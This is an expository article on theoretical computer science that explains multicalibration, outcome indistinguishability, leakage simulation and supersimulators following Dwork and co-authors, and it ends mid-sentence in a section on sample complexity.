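# Cynthia Dwork and co-authors on pseudorandomness and multi-group fairness

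## What does it mean for predictions to be fair to many overlapping groups?

Prediction algorithms give people scores, such as the estimated chance that a borrower will repay a mortgage, that a patient will live another five years, or that a student will graduate. Multi-group fairness is a family of mathematical requirements on these scores, based on the idea that a score should mean the same thing whichever groups a person belongs to. The groups may be very numerous and may overlap, so one borrower can belong to the groups of women, tenants and tenants under thirty. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, describe the approach as a bridge between the older notions of group fairness, which compares averages across a few (typically disjoint) demographic groups, and individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people.

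*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, by Cynthia Dwork, Daniel Lee, Huijia Lin and Pranay Tankala (Conference on Learning Theory, 2023; revised 2025), connects these requirements to pseudorandomness, the part of theoretical computer science that studies when a simple object can pass for a complicated one. The paper links fairness to leakage simulation, a problem in cryptography, and to regularity lemmas, which approximate complicated graphs by simple ones. Both links depend on restating what fairness to many groups means.

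### Why a few large groups are not enough

A classifier can look fair on each listed attribute separately and still be grossly unfair. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population divided evenly and independently by race and gender, and a classifier that accepts only black men and white women, all of them. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but rejects every black woman. They propose imposing the fairness condition on a huge structured collection of subgroups, such as all combinations of the protected attributes.

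In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) independently reached a similar idea using probabilities. They give the example of a mortgage lender and a community whose members are, on average, unlikely to repay. A lender seeking profit may model the rest of the population carefully but give everyone in this community the same low score. If that score equals the community's average repayment rate, it is perfectly accurate for the community as a whole, but it disadvantages the members who would have repaid.

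Being accurate on every conceivable subgroup would require perfect prediction, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the subgroup of people it gets wrong. Limited data makes that impossible, so both teams fix the groups in advance, as a collection of functions that a computer can evaluate from a person's data, such as conjunctions of four attributes or small decision trees. A richer collection gives a stronger guarantee. The groups need not refer to race or gender.

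Kearns and colleagues consider yes-or-no decisions and equalise acceptance rates or false positive rates across groups, whereas Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require predicted probabilities to be accurate. The latter defend their choice with an example in which a forecaster gives each of ten days a 0.8 chance of rain in city A and a 0.2 chance in city B, and it then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts match how often it rained in each city. But on the dry days, the forecast chance of rain was 0.8 in A and only 0.2 in B, so the forecasts would violate a rule that equalises error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede that accurate probabilities do not correct for data distorted by past discrimination, and that someone who wants to correct for that discrimination may deliberately depart from accuracy.

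### From calibration to multicalibration

Let $i$ be a random individual from the population. Each individual has one of $\ell$ possible outcomes, with $\ell = 2$ for yes-or-no outcomes. A *predictor* $p$ is a function that gives each individual a probability for each possible outcome. The *real outcome* $o^*_i$ is what happens to the individual. The *modelled outcome* $\tilde o_i$ is a random draw from the predictor's probabilities. For example, if a borrower's predicted chance of repaying is 0.7, the modelled outcome is "repays" with probability 0.7. The *group collection* $C$ is a set of functions, fixed in advance, that encode group membership. In the simplest case, each function $c$ in $C$ corresponds to one group, and $c(i)$ is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else.

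A predictor is *calibrated* if outcomes occur at the predicted rate within each *level set*, the set of all individuals who receive the same prediction. For example, four in ten people with score 0.4 repay. *Multiaccuracy* requires predictions to be right on average within every group in $C$, without checking each level set separately. *Multicalibration* requires calibration within every group in $C$. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, as well as multiaccuracy under a slightly different name. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022) later added *calibrated multiaccuracy*, which combines multiaccuracy with calibration over the whole population, in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*.

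For yes-or-no outcomes the definitions fit on two lines. In the form that Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, use, with the symbols adapted, multiaccuracy with error $\varepsilon$ requires for every $c$ in $C$ that

$$\big|\,\mathbf{E}[\,c(i)\,(o^*_i - p_i)\,]\,\big| \le \varepsilon,$$

and multicalibration requires that

$$\mathbf{E}\,\big|\,\mathbf{E}[\,c(i)\,(o^*_i - p_i) \mid p_i\,]\,\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

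In the second line, the absolute value is inside the outer average, so a group's error at one score can no longer cancel an opposite error at another.

Such cancelling is easy to arrange. Take 400 borrowers, half from a town and half from the country around it, with a hundred in each cell of this table:

| | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Town | 50 repay | 50 repay |
| Country | 30 repay | 70 repay |

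The scores are calibrated over the whole population, since 80 of the 200 people with score 0.4 repay and 120 of the 200 with score 0.6 do. The predictor is also multiaccurate for town and country, because each group's average score and repayment rate are both 0.5. So it satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy exactly. Multicalibration rules it out, however, because the scores don't help predict repayment among town borrowers and understate the real differences among country borrowers.

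In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) call calibrated multiaccuracy the "Goldilocks zone" because it takes about as much computation as multiaccuracy, much less than multicalibration, and recovers many of multicalibration's uses in learning theory. Those uses don't include fairness to town borrowers, and the table shows that predictions meeting the weaker notion can still be unfair to them.

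### Telling real outcomes from modelled ones

Each patient either survives five years or does not, and this happens only once. Nobody observes the "true" probability of survival, so it is unclear what it would mean for a prediction about one person to be correct. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) instead ask whether a test can tell the outcomes that the predictor generates from the outcomes that really happened.

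Such a test is a *distinguisher*, an algorithm $A$ that takes an individual and an outcome and returns 0 or 1. For a family of distinguishers, the predictor satisfies *outcome indistinguishability* with margin $\varepsilon$ if every $A$ in the family returns 1 almost equally often on real and on modelled outcomes:

$$\big|\Pr[A(i, o^*_i; p) = 1] - \Pr[A(i, \tilde o_i; p) = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

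Predictions can pass every efficient test of this basic kind and still be inaccurate. Suppose that half of the population is certain to have the outcome, the other half is certain not to, and no efficient algorithm can tell the halves apart. Then predicting 1/2 for everybody passes all these tests, although each prediction is off by 1/2.

The notation $A(\ldots; p)$ does not specify how much of the predictor the distinguisher may use, and Dwork, Kim and colleagues define four levels of access. Their example is a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board has patient files, each with an outcome, and must determine whether the outcomes are real or modelled. The last column gives the size of a predictor that is guaranteed to exist, however complicated the real process behind the outcomes. Here $s$ is the distinguishers' circuit size, $q$ is the number of queries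 they make, and $d$ is the number of bits that describe an individual.

| Access to the predictor | What the board has besides the files | Matching fairness notion | Sufficient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Multiaccuracy | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| One prediction | The prediction for each patient in the files | Multicalibration | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Queries | Predictions for any patient, real or invented | None | $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
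| Full code | The program itself | None | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$, for distinguishers of polynomial size |

In the first row, each side translates directly into the other. A group $S$ gives the distinguisher that returns 1 exactly when $i$ is in $S$ and the outcome is 1. Its advantage in telling real from modelled outcomes, divided by the share of the population in $S$, is exactly the error in the average prediction for $S$. Conversely, a distinguisher $A$ gives two groups: the individuals for whom $A$ returns 1 when the outcome is 0, and those for whom it returns 1 when the outcome is 1. If predictions are right on average in both groups, $A$ has almost no advantage. In the second row, the same translation applies to the overlap of each group with each level set, which is why a distinguisher needs the individual's prediction to check calibration. The families on the two sides are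 closely related but not identical, and the translation changes the error margins somewhat.

Beyond the second level, the computation required grows steeply, and some such growth is unavoidable under a standard assumption about how hard it is to count cliques (sets of mutually connected points) in a graph. The board's extra power comes from asking the program questions that depend on the case at hand. A board that can query the program only before it sees the file, and then keeps a short summary of the answers, gains essentially nothing over the second level. Dwork, Kim and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores, in criminal courts for instance, should be able to query the program and not only see a record of its past predictions.

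### Three definitions by statistical distance

Dwork, Lee and colleagues still compare real with modelled outcomes, but they measure the difference by *statistical distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two random variables assign to the same event. A distance of 0 means that the two variables have the same distribution. In their definitions below, $\delta(X, Y)$ is the distance between $X$ and $Y$.

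- A predictor is multiaccurate if, for every $c$ in $C$, the pairs $(c(i), \tilde o_i)$ and $(c(i), o^*_i)$ are within $\varepsilon$ of each other.
- It is multicalibrated if, for every $c$ in $C$, the triples $(c(i), \tilde o_i, p_i)$ and $(c(i), o^*_i, p_i)$ are within $\varepsilon$.
- It is strictly multicalibrated if $\mathbf{E}\big[\max_{c \in C}\, \delta\big((c(i), \tilde o_i),\, (c(i), o^*_i) \mid p_i\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$.

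Because statistical distance covers every event, the test on a triple can be arbitrarily complex. But its only information about the individual is one group value, one outcome and one prediction.

These definitions allow any finite set of outcomes, and group functions can take values other than 0 and 1, so $c(i)$ can be an age band or a postcode. However, if $c(i)$ is so fine-grained that it identifies the individual, the triples can be close only if the predictor agrees almost everywhere with the true probabilities. For this reason, the algorithms of Dwork, Lee and colleagues use group functions with discrete values. The third definition had not been named before, although they observe that earlier multicalibration algorithms already achieved it.

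These definitions also weight errors by the size of the group. For a group that makes up a share $g$ of the population, multiaccuracy with margin $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in the average prediction by $\varepsilon/g$, so at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ a group that is 1% of the population has no protection. The original definitions applied within each group separately and exempted small groups. In the yes-or-no case, with 0-or-1 group functions and a collection that contains the complement of each of its groups, the two kinds of definition are equivalent up to a polynomial change in $\varepsilon$. For example, converting the new version of multiaccuracy to the old one turns $\varepsilon$ into $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

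Deleting the prediction from both triples cannot increase the distance between them, so multicalibration implies multiaccuracy with the same $\varepsilon$. The distance between the triples equals the average, over predictions, of the distance between the pairs given that prediction. Multicalibration bounds this average for the worst group. Strict multicalibration bounds the average obtained by using the worst group on each level set, which is at least as large, so it implies multicalibration with the same $\varepsilon$.

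### Two examples that separate them

Neither implication reverses. An example with two people shows this for the lower one. Each person's outcome is a fair coin flip, but the predictor gives one of them probability 0 and the other probability 1. The only group is everybody. For a randomly chosen person, the modelled outcome and the real outcome are each 1 half of the time, so the predictor is perfectly multiaccurate. When the prediction is included with the outcome, the distance between the modelled and real distributions is 1/2, because modelled outcomes always agree with the prediction and real outcomes agree with it only half of the time.

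An example that separates multicalibration from its strict version needs more people, because it needs many level sets, each with predictions that are wrong for a different group. The example has 100 people in ten rows of ten. In row $j$, the first $j$ people are certain to have the outcome and the others are certain not to. The predictor gives everyone in row $j$ the probability $j/10$, which is the correct average for the row. There are ten groups, and group $j$ consists of the first $j$ people in row $j$.

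In row 5, the five group members all have the outcome, the other five people do not, and all ten have a prediction of 0.5. Real outcomes match group membership exactly, while modelled outcomes don't depend on it, so the distance between the pairs within the row is 1/2. In general, the distance in row $j$ is $2v(1-v)$ with $v = j/10$. Group 5 has no members in the other nine rows and its error there is zero, so its overall error is a tenth of 1/2, or 0.05. No other group has a larger error, so the predictor's multicalibration error is 0.05, which seems small.

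For the strict error, take the worst group in each row and average over the rows:

$$\tfrac{1}{10}\,(0.18 + 0.32 + 0.42 + 0.48 + 0.50 + 0.48 + 0.42 + 0.32 + 0.18 + 0) = 0.33.$$

With $m$ rows of $m$ people the first error is at most $1/(2m)$ and shrinks to nothing. The second tends to 1/3.

Dwork, Lee and colleagues think that this matters outside contrived grids if multicalibration is to serve as a certificate of fairness. A regulator who reads "multicalibration error 0.05" may assume that most scores can be trusted for all the listed groups. In the grid, nine of the ten scores are badly wrong for some group, but the error figure doesn't reveal this because each group is affected at only one score. Dwork and colleagues call such behaviour "clearly undesirable". Under strict multicalibration, most level sets must be right for all groups in $C$ at once, so a person with a given score can usually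 rely on it without asking which group the predictor failed there. The strict error is still an average, though, so a few level sets may fail.

### Closing the gap by rounding

The grid predictor's failure depends on its many distinct scores, so reducing their number repairs it. Rounding every prediction to the nearest point of a fixed grid merges many old level sets into one. On each merged level set, any single group's error, weighted by the size of that set, is at most the old multicalibration error $\varepsilon$ plus the error that rounding adds. Summing over the level sets gives the bound that Dwork, Lee and colleagues prove: if the grid has $G$ points and rounding moves no prediction by more than $\eta$, the strict error is at most $G\varepsilon + \eta$.

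With $m = 10$, the bound does not help. With $m = 1{,}000$, the multicalibration error is 0.0005, but the strict error is still one third. Rounding the predictions to multiples of 0.05 leaves 21 possible scores and moves each prediction by at most 0.025, so the strict error drops to at most $21 \times 0.0005 + 0.025$, which is under 0.04.

Rounding requires a much smaller initial error as the number of outcomes grows, because a grid over probability distributions on $\ell$ outcomes needs on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^{\ell-1}$ points. For small enough $\varepsilon$, guaranteeing a strict error of $4\varepsilon$ this way requires an initial multicalibration error of $\varepsilon^\ell$. A strict error of 0.04 therefore requires an initial error of 0.0001 with two outcomes and $10^{-20}$ with ten, and the latter is too small for any real data set to confirm. Rounding is reasonable for yes-or-no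 predictions, but with many outcomes it makes more sense to aim for the strict version from the start.

Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023) encountered the same gap at about the same time. In *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, they independently defined *swap multicalibration*, which also takes the worst group separately on each level set but measures error by correlation instead of statistical distance. They point out that their version automatically extends to weighted averages of the group functions, while the strict version might not, and that the strict version seems to need a more powerful learning procedure for real-valued group functions. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) has results that closely parallel those on the grid and on rounding. It shows that a predictor's swap error can exceed its ordinary error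 by a factor equal to the number of distinct predictions, and that coarsening the predictions reduces the swap error to roughly the square root of the ordinary error. With two outcomes, rounding to strict multicalibration also increases the error to roughly its square root, from $\varepsilon^2$ to $4\varepsilon$.

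## Why is faking leaked information the same problem as fair prediction?

Multiaccuracy, the weakest of the three notions, has a counterpart in cryptography that arose from devices that leak information. A chip that encrypts data leaks information about its secret key through its timing or power use, and an attacker who measures these can break a cipher that is secure in theory. *A Leakage-Resilient Mode of Operation* (2009) proposes a stream cipher, which turns a secret state into a long random-looking stream one block at a time. It proves the cipher secure against such attacks under conditions that include a limit on how much leaks in each round. In the formal model, the attacker picks a function in each round and learns its output, a few bits long, on the part of the secret state then in use.

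The attacker may pick a leakage function that no real computer could evaluate, which makes security harder to prove. Security proofs usually turn an attack on the cipher into an attack on one of its components, and this requires giving the attacker the leaked bits using a reasonable amount of computation.

*How to fake auxiliary input* (Jetchev and Pietrzak, 2014) solves this by replacing the leak with a fake. Let $X$ be the secret and $Z$ the short leak, which may depend on $X$ in any way and be partly random. Jetchev and Pietrzak show that for any family of distinguishers there is a simulator $h$, not vastly more complex than the distinguishers, such that no distinguisher in the family can distinguish $(X, Z)$ from $(X, h(X))$ with an advantage above $\varepsilon$. The proof can then treat the leak as the output of a quick computation. They used this to give a simpler security proof for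 the 2009 cipher.

A leak that the simulator can fake may still be informative, because the simulator reads the secret. If the leak is the first bit of the key, the simulator copies that bit. Simulation removes the danger from a leak's complexity. The leak's content can still help an attacker, but only a little, because the leak is short. Skorski (2015), in *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited*, quotes a bound of $4q\sqrt{\varepsilon_F 2^\lambda}$ on an attacker's advantage over $q$ rounds, where $\lambda$ is the number of bits that leak per round and $\varepsilon_F$ is the best advantage against the cipher's main component. Each extra bit leaked per round multiplies the bound by only $\sqrt 2$.

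### Why the fake only has to fool tests

Copying $Z$ exactly would require a table of the probability of every leak for every value of the secret, which would be far too large. Requiring only a small statistical distance does not help either. In Skorski's example, the leak is one bit, $f(X)$, where $f$ is so hard that even enormous circuits cannot predict it. Any feasible simulator produces a pair of secret and leak at statistical distance at least 1/4 from the real pair. Yet a fair coin flip in place of the leaked bit passes every feasible test, as the prediction of 1/2 for everybody did in the example of the two halves.

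It is easy to build a simulator that fools one given distinguisher. To get a single simulator that fools all of them, Jetchev and Pietrzak use the min-max theorem of game theory, which lets the two players swap the order in which they move. It is harder to keep the simulator small when $\varepsilon$ is tiny, and in cryptography $\varepsilon$ may be $2^{-40}$ or less. Skorski found that Jetchev and Pietrzak's simulator grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, not $1/\varepsilon^2$ as they had stated, and gave a different construction that does achieve $1/\varepsilon^2$. For the 2009 cipher built from the standard block cipher AES-256, with three bits leaking in each of 16 rounds and a target advantage of $2^{-40}$, Skorski's bound guarantees security against attackers with circuits of size up to $2^{66}$, while the earlier bounds guarantee nothing.

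### The regularity lemma

Complexity theorists already had a theorem of this kind. In 2009 Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved the *complexity-theoretic regularity lemma*, which extends an idea from graph theory to arbitrary functions and arbitrary families of tests. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, give the version for Boolean circuits, whose size is their number of logic gates. Take any target function $g$ that assigns a probability to each string of $n$ bits, any size $s$ and any margin $\varepsilon$. Then there is a simulator $h$ of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ such that every distinguisher $A$ of size at most $s$ satisfies

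$$\big|\,\mathbf{E}[A(x, y)] - \mathbf{E}[A(x, \tilde y)]\,\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ is a uniformly random string, $y$ is 1 with probability $g(x)$, and $\tilde y$ is 1 with probability $h(x)$. The bound on the simulator's size does not depend on how complex the target is.

The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ arises because the simulator is a sum of fewer than $2/\varepsilon^2$ test functions, each multiplied by $\pm\varepsilon/2$, with the total cut off at 0 and 1. Each test uses about $s$ gates, so the whole sum uses about $s/\varepsilon^2$.

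The lemma translates into a statement about groups, just as outcome indistinguishability does. Since $y$ is either 0 or 1, only $f_A(x) = A(x,1) - A(x,0)$ affects the difference, and the condition becomes

$$\big|\,\mathbf{E}[\,f_A(x)\,(g(x) - h(x))\,]\,\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

This is the definition of multiaccuracy for yes-or-no outcomes, with $f_A$ as the group function, $h$ as the predictor, and $g(x)$ as the true probability of the outcome. So for a given family of tests, the regularity lemma guarantees that a multiaccurate predictor exists and bounds that predictor's size.

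### Matching the parts

For leaks of more than one bit, Dwork, Lee and colleagues match leakage simulation with outcome indistinguishability part by part:

| Leakage simulation | Fair prediction |
|---|---|
| Secret $X$ | Individual $i$ |
| Leak $Z$ | Real outcome $o^*_i$ |
| Simulator $h$ | Predictor $p$ |
| Fake leak, drawn from $h(X)$ | Modelled outcome $\tilde o_i$ |
| Attacker's test of a secret and a leak | Group test of an individual and an outcome |
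| $\lambda$ leaked bits | $\ell = 2^\lambda$ possible outcomes |

The attacker's test has no access to the simulator's code or to the probabilities from which the simulator drew the fake leak. Leakage simulation is therefore the no-access level of outcome indistinguishability, which corresponds to multiaccuracy. Dwork, Lee and colleagues call multiaccuracy a "moral equivalent" of leakage simulation. They also note that the 2009 and 2014 simulator algorithms closely resemble the multiaccuracy algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed for fairness.

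A security proof only requires that a simulator exist, whereas a lender needs an actual predictor, learned from a limited number of past borrowers. Dwork and Tankala describe the fairness notions as stronger, constructive versions of regularity because they come with procedures for learning the predictor from data. Cryptographers had closely studied how large a simulator must be, but nobody had yet asked how large a multiaccurate predictor must be.

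### A lower bound on the complexity of fair predictors

Cryptography offers some reason to hope for very small predictors. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string, and it can fool tests that run much longer than it does. By analogy, there might be a small predictor that is multiaccurate for a collection of groups much more complex than the predictor.

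Chen, Chung and Liao (2018), in *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input*, rule this out for a broad class of constructions. They prove that a simulator for $\lambda$ leaked bits may need on the order of $2^\lambda/\varepsilon^2$ calls to the distinguishers, and they construct one that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The $2^\lambda$ possible leaks correspond to the $\ell$ possible outcomes in prediction, so a multiaccurate predictor may need on the order of $\ell/\varepsilon^2$ calls to the group functions. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 20,000 calls for two outcomes and 100,000 for ten, up to a constant factor. Dwork, Lee and colleagues derive this result, the first lower bound on the complexity of multiaccurate predictors relative to their groups. The bound is for the worst case. For example, if the only group is the whole population, the predictor can give everyone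 the average and needs no calls.

The bound rests on two restrictions:

- The predictor uses the group functions as black boxes. It can run them and read their answers, but it cannot exploit how they work inside.
- To make a prediction for one individual, it runs the group functions on that individual only. A program that scores a borrower may ask whether this borrower is a tenant under thirty, but not whether some other borrower is.

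According to Dwork, Lee and colleagues, every algorithm in the literature for leakage simulation, multiaccuracy or multicalibration satisfies the second restriction. An algorithm that beats the bound would therefore have to work on a different principle.

The bound also applies to multicalibration, because multicalibration implies multiaccuracy, but it doesn't settle whether multicalibration needs even more calls. For a version close to strict multicalibration, the number of calls in the constructions that Dwork and Tankala cite grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$.

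Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan had already given two counterexamples that hold without the black-box restriction. One fixes a simulator size $s'$ and draws the target $g$ at random from a family of hash functions that need about $n s'$ gates, which makes them slightly too complex for circuits of size $s'$. Circuits of size $s'$ are so few compared with the possible targets that, with high probability, none has a correlation above 1/10 with $g$. A distinguisher that computes $g$ and compares it with the outcome therefore distinguishes every simulator of size $s'$ from $g$, although it is only about $n$ times larger than the simulator. The other counterexample uses randomness extractors, functions that turn weakly random data into nearly uniform bits.

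### Simulators that fool larger tests

Given these results, a simulator that fools tests much larger than itself looks impossible. Dwork and Tankala (2026), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, a paper that supersedes *Supersimulators*, prove that such simulators exist for every target function. They call them *supersimulators*. What makes them possible is a change in the order of the quantifiers:

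- In the 2009 lemma, someone names a target $g$ and a size $s$, and there is then a simulator of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ that fools all tests of size $s$.
- In the new lemma, someone names only a yes-or-no target $g$ and a power $k$. There is then some size $s$, between $n$ and $n^{k^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$, and a simulator of size at most $s$ that fools all tests of size $s^k$.

The size $s$ may depend on the target, but it has an upper bound that depends only on $n$, $k$ and $\varepsilon$. For example, let $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 1/10$, and suppose that $g$ is too complex for any circuit of polynomial size to approximate. There is still a simulator of some polynomial size $s$ that no test of size up to $s^{100}$ can distinguish from $g$ with an advantage above 1/10.

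For these values Dwork and Tankala put the ceiling at about $n^{10^{300}}$, which is polynomial because the exponent does not grow with $n$. But a lookup table for $g$ has $2^n$ entries and fools every test perfectly, and the ceiling is lower than $2^n$ only once $n$ exceeds roughly $10^{303}$. No input that long could physically exist, so in practice the lemma with these values offers no improvement over the lookup table.

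The ceiling comes from the construction, which starts with a constant function as the simulator and searches for a test that catches it, among all tests up to the $k$-th power of its size. If the search finds one, a small multiple of that test is added to the simulator. The simulator is now larger, so the search moves on to larger tests. As in the ordinary lemma, the process stops after fewer than $2/\varepsilon^2$ corrections, because that limit does not depend on how complex the tests are. Each correction can raise the simulator's size to roughly its $k$-th power, so the exponent is multiplied by $k$ up to $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ times. When the search finds no such test, the current simulator fools every test up to the $k$-th power of its own size. Dwork and Tankala's intuition is that accuracy cannot improve substantially many times as the circuit size grows, so at some size even a far larger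 circuit would gain little.

The 2009 counterexamples don't contradict this, because their target is chosen to defeat simulators of a size fixed in advance. The hash function that defeats all simulators of size $s'$ has a circuit of size about $n s'$, so a simulator with that many gates can compute it exactly. A supersimulator is built for a target that is already fixed, and it only has to work at one size below the upper limit.

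The black-box bound also still holds. It applies to the number of calls the simulator makes to tests, which constrains the simulator's size only if those tests are about as large as the ones it must fool. A supersimulator consists of tests that the search found while the simulator was still small, and these are far smaller than the tests it eventually fools. Dwork and Tankala attribute the difference to the black-box requirement and conclude that dropping it changes which combinations of simulator size and test size are possible.

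Supersimulators were already implicit in the original work on outcome indistinguishability, because a distinguisher that reads a predictor's full code must be larger than the predictor. Dwork and Tankala also mention a related 2018 result on key agreement in cryptography. For fair prediction, their lemma means that every population has a multiaccurate predictor simpler than the groups it is accurate for. But the predictor's size depends on the population, so a regulator who fixes the groups in advance might not get a predictor simpler than those groups.

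### Two uses of supersimulators

*Property testing* means deciding whether an unknown function has some property, such as being 1 on at least half of all inputs, from its values on a small random sample of inputs. The tester must usually accept functions that have the property and usually reject functions that are far from having it. Eric Blais and Yuichi Yoshida showed in 2019 that a fixed number of samples is enough exactly when the property depends, roughly, only on the function's averages over the parts of some fixed partition of the inputs. Finding which part an input belongs to may take exponential time in their partition. Dwork and Tankala prove that if a circuit of size $s$ can test the property from $m$ samples, then a circuit of size $2^{O(m)}s$ can sort inputs into the parts of a partition of this kind.

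Their proof applies simulation twice. It first replaces the unknown function with a simulator slightly larger than the tester, then replaces the tester with a simulator that has a simple structure. The second simulator has to fool tests that are built from the first and are slightly larger than the second simulator itself. The supersimulator lemma provides such a simulator, which the ordinary regularity lemma cannot do.

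The other use concerns telling which of two probability distributions produced $k$ independent samples, all drawn from the same distribution. With unlimited computing power, the best advantage is the statistical distance between the two distributions of $k$-sample lists. The best advantage of efficient tests is harder to find. Dwork and Tankala turn this into a prediction problem. A fair coin decides which distribution a sample is drawn from, and the predictor estimates the coin's outcome from the sample. Grouping the samples by the modelled outcome instead of the real one gives two substitute distributions. If the predictor is multiaccurate and calibrated, efficient tests can barely tell each substitute from its original. The statistical distance between the substitutes' $k$-sample lists then approximates the best advantage of efficient tests on the originals, with an error of at most $k\varepsilon$.

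In this approximation, the distance is at least what tests of size $s$ achieve and at most what tests of a larger size $s'$ achieve, up to the error. An earlier version based on multicalibration had $s'$ of order $sk/\varepsilon^6$. Calibrated multiaccuracy, which is easier to obtain, reduces the leading term to $sk/\varepsilon^2$. The gap between $s$ and $s'$ remains because the best test on $k$ samples runs the predictor on each of them, so it is at least $k$ times larger than the predictor. A supersimulator also fools tests of that size, so using one as the predictor makes the two sizes equal. That common size depends on the pair of distributions and lies between $s$ and $k^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}s$.

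## How is such a predictor built when there are more than two outcomes?

When there are only two outcomes, a prediction is a single number, which an algorithm corrects by moving it up or down. A prediction over $\ell$ outcomes is a list of $\ell$ probabilities that must add up to 1, so lowering one means raising at least one other. How an algorithm spreads these changes affects how many corrections it makes and how much data it uses. Dwork, Lee and colleagues took their method from cryptography, where Chen and colleagues had built a leakage simulator with *no-regret learning*, a technique for making repeated decisions. The same technique builds multicalibrated predictors.

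### One round of the algorithm

The algorithm first gives every individual the uniform prediction, $1/\ell$ for each outcome. It then repeats these steps:

1. Search the family of distinguishers for a test $A$ that returns 1 on modelled outcomes more often than on real ones, by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$. If there is no such test, stop.
2. Treat the test's output as a loss. For individual $j$, outcome $o$ has the loss $L_j(o) = A(j, o; p)$.
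3. Update every individual's prediction by moving probability away from outcomes with a high loss.

The family contains the opposite, $1 - A$, of each test $A$, so the search also finds tests that return 1 too often on real outcomes. When the search fails, the predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability for this family by definition. In the multiplicative version of the third step, with step size $\gamma$, the new prediction is

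$$p'_j(o) = \frac{p_j(o)\,e^{-\gamma L_j(o)}}{\sum_{o'} p_j(o')\,e^{-\gamma L_j(o')}}.$$

Suppose that a loan can end in three ways: repaid on time, repaid late, or in default. Half of the borrowers are tenants, and a tenth of the tenants default. Under the uniform prediction, a test that returns 1 only for tenants who default returns 1 on 1/6 of modelled outcomes and 1/20 of real ones. The difference is 0.117, which exceeds a margin of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so default has loss 1 for tenants and all other losses are 0. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the update multiplies each tenant's probability of default by $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$, rescales the tenant's three probabilities to add up to 1, and leaves other borrowers' predictions unchanged. A tenant's predicted probability of default falls from 0.333 to 0.311, and the other two probabilities rise to 0.344.

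The test still succeeds, now with a difference of 0.106, so the algorithm can use it again. A second update lowers the probability of default to 0.290 and the difference to 0.095, and the algorithm must then find another test or stop. The predicted default rate for tenants is still nearly three times the actual rate.

The algorithm stores the tests it has found, in order, and replays the updates to compute anyone's prediction, so it does not need to store a prediction for each person.

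### Why it has to stop

In no-regret learning, a player chooses a probability distribution over $\ell$ options in each of $T$ rounds. An adversary then sets a loss between 0 and 1 for every option, and the player sees all the losses. An update rule has a *no-regret guarantee* if, for every sequence of losses, the player's average expected loss is at most $\varepsilon$ more than the average loss from playing any single option in every round.

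The algorithm plays one such game for each individual, with the outcomes as options. The proof compares each individual's predictions with the choice of always playing that individual's real outcome. Averaging over the population turns the guarantee into

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbf{E}\big[A_t(i, \tilde o_i^{(t)}; p^{(t)})\big] - \mathbf{E}\big[A_t(i, o^*_i; p^{(t)})\big]\Big) \le \varepsilon,$$

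where $A_t$ is the test that the algorithm found in round $t$. But the algorithm picked each $A_t$ because its advantage was above $\varepsilon$, and numbers above $\varepsilon$ cannot have an average of at most $\varepsilon$. So the search fails before it has found $T$ tests. Earlier analyses needed a separate proof for each update rule, which tracked the distance between the predictor and the true probabilities.

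The size of $T$ depends on the update rule. Additive updates, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used, subtract a multiple of each outcome's loss from its probability and then move to the nearest valid distribution. They need at most $2\ell/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, while multiplicative updates need at most $2\ln\ell/\varepsilon^2$. For ten outcomes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the additive bound is 2,000 rounds and the multiplicative bound is about 460. The additive bound is larger because it grows with the Euclidean length of the list of losses, which can be as large as $\sqrt\ell$, whereas the multiplicative bound depends on the losses only through the largest one, which is at most 1.

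Additive updates can start from any predictor. The bound on the number of rounds is proportional to the average squared distance between the initial predictions and the true probabilities, so a lender with a decent existing model can need fewer rounds by starting from it. Starting from an existing model is riskier with multiplicative updates, because they can never raise a probability that starts at 0.

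### How much data it takes

In practice, the algorithm has to estimate each test's advantage from data. Dwork, Lee and colleagues draw a fresh batch of individuals and outcomes in every round. With $N$ tests, a batch of about $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ individuals is enough to estimate all the advantages at once. The total over all rounds is about $\log\ell \cdot \log N/\varepsilon^4$, so the amount of data needed grows with the number of tests.

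For multicalibration, a test consists of a group function $c$ and a set of triples, each made up of a group value, an outcome and a prediction rounded to a grid. The test returns 1 when the individual's triple is in the set. With $m$ possible group values and $G$ grid points, there are $|C| \cdot 2^{m\ell G}$ tests. The grid needs fewer than $(4/\varepsilon)^{\ell-1}$ points, so the number of samples is at most of order

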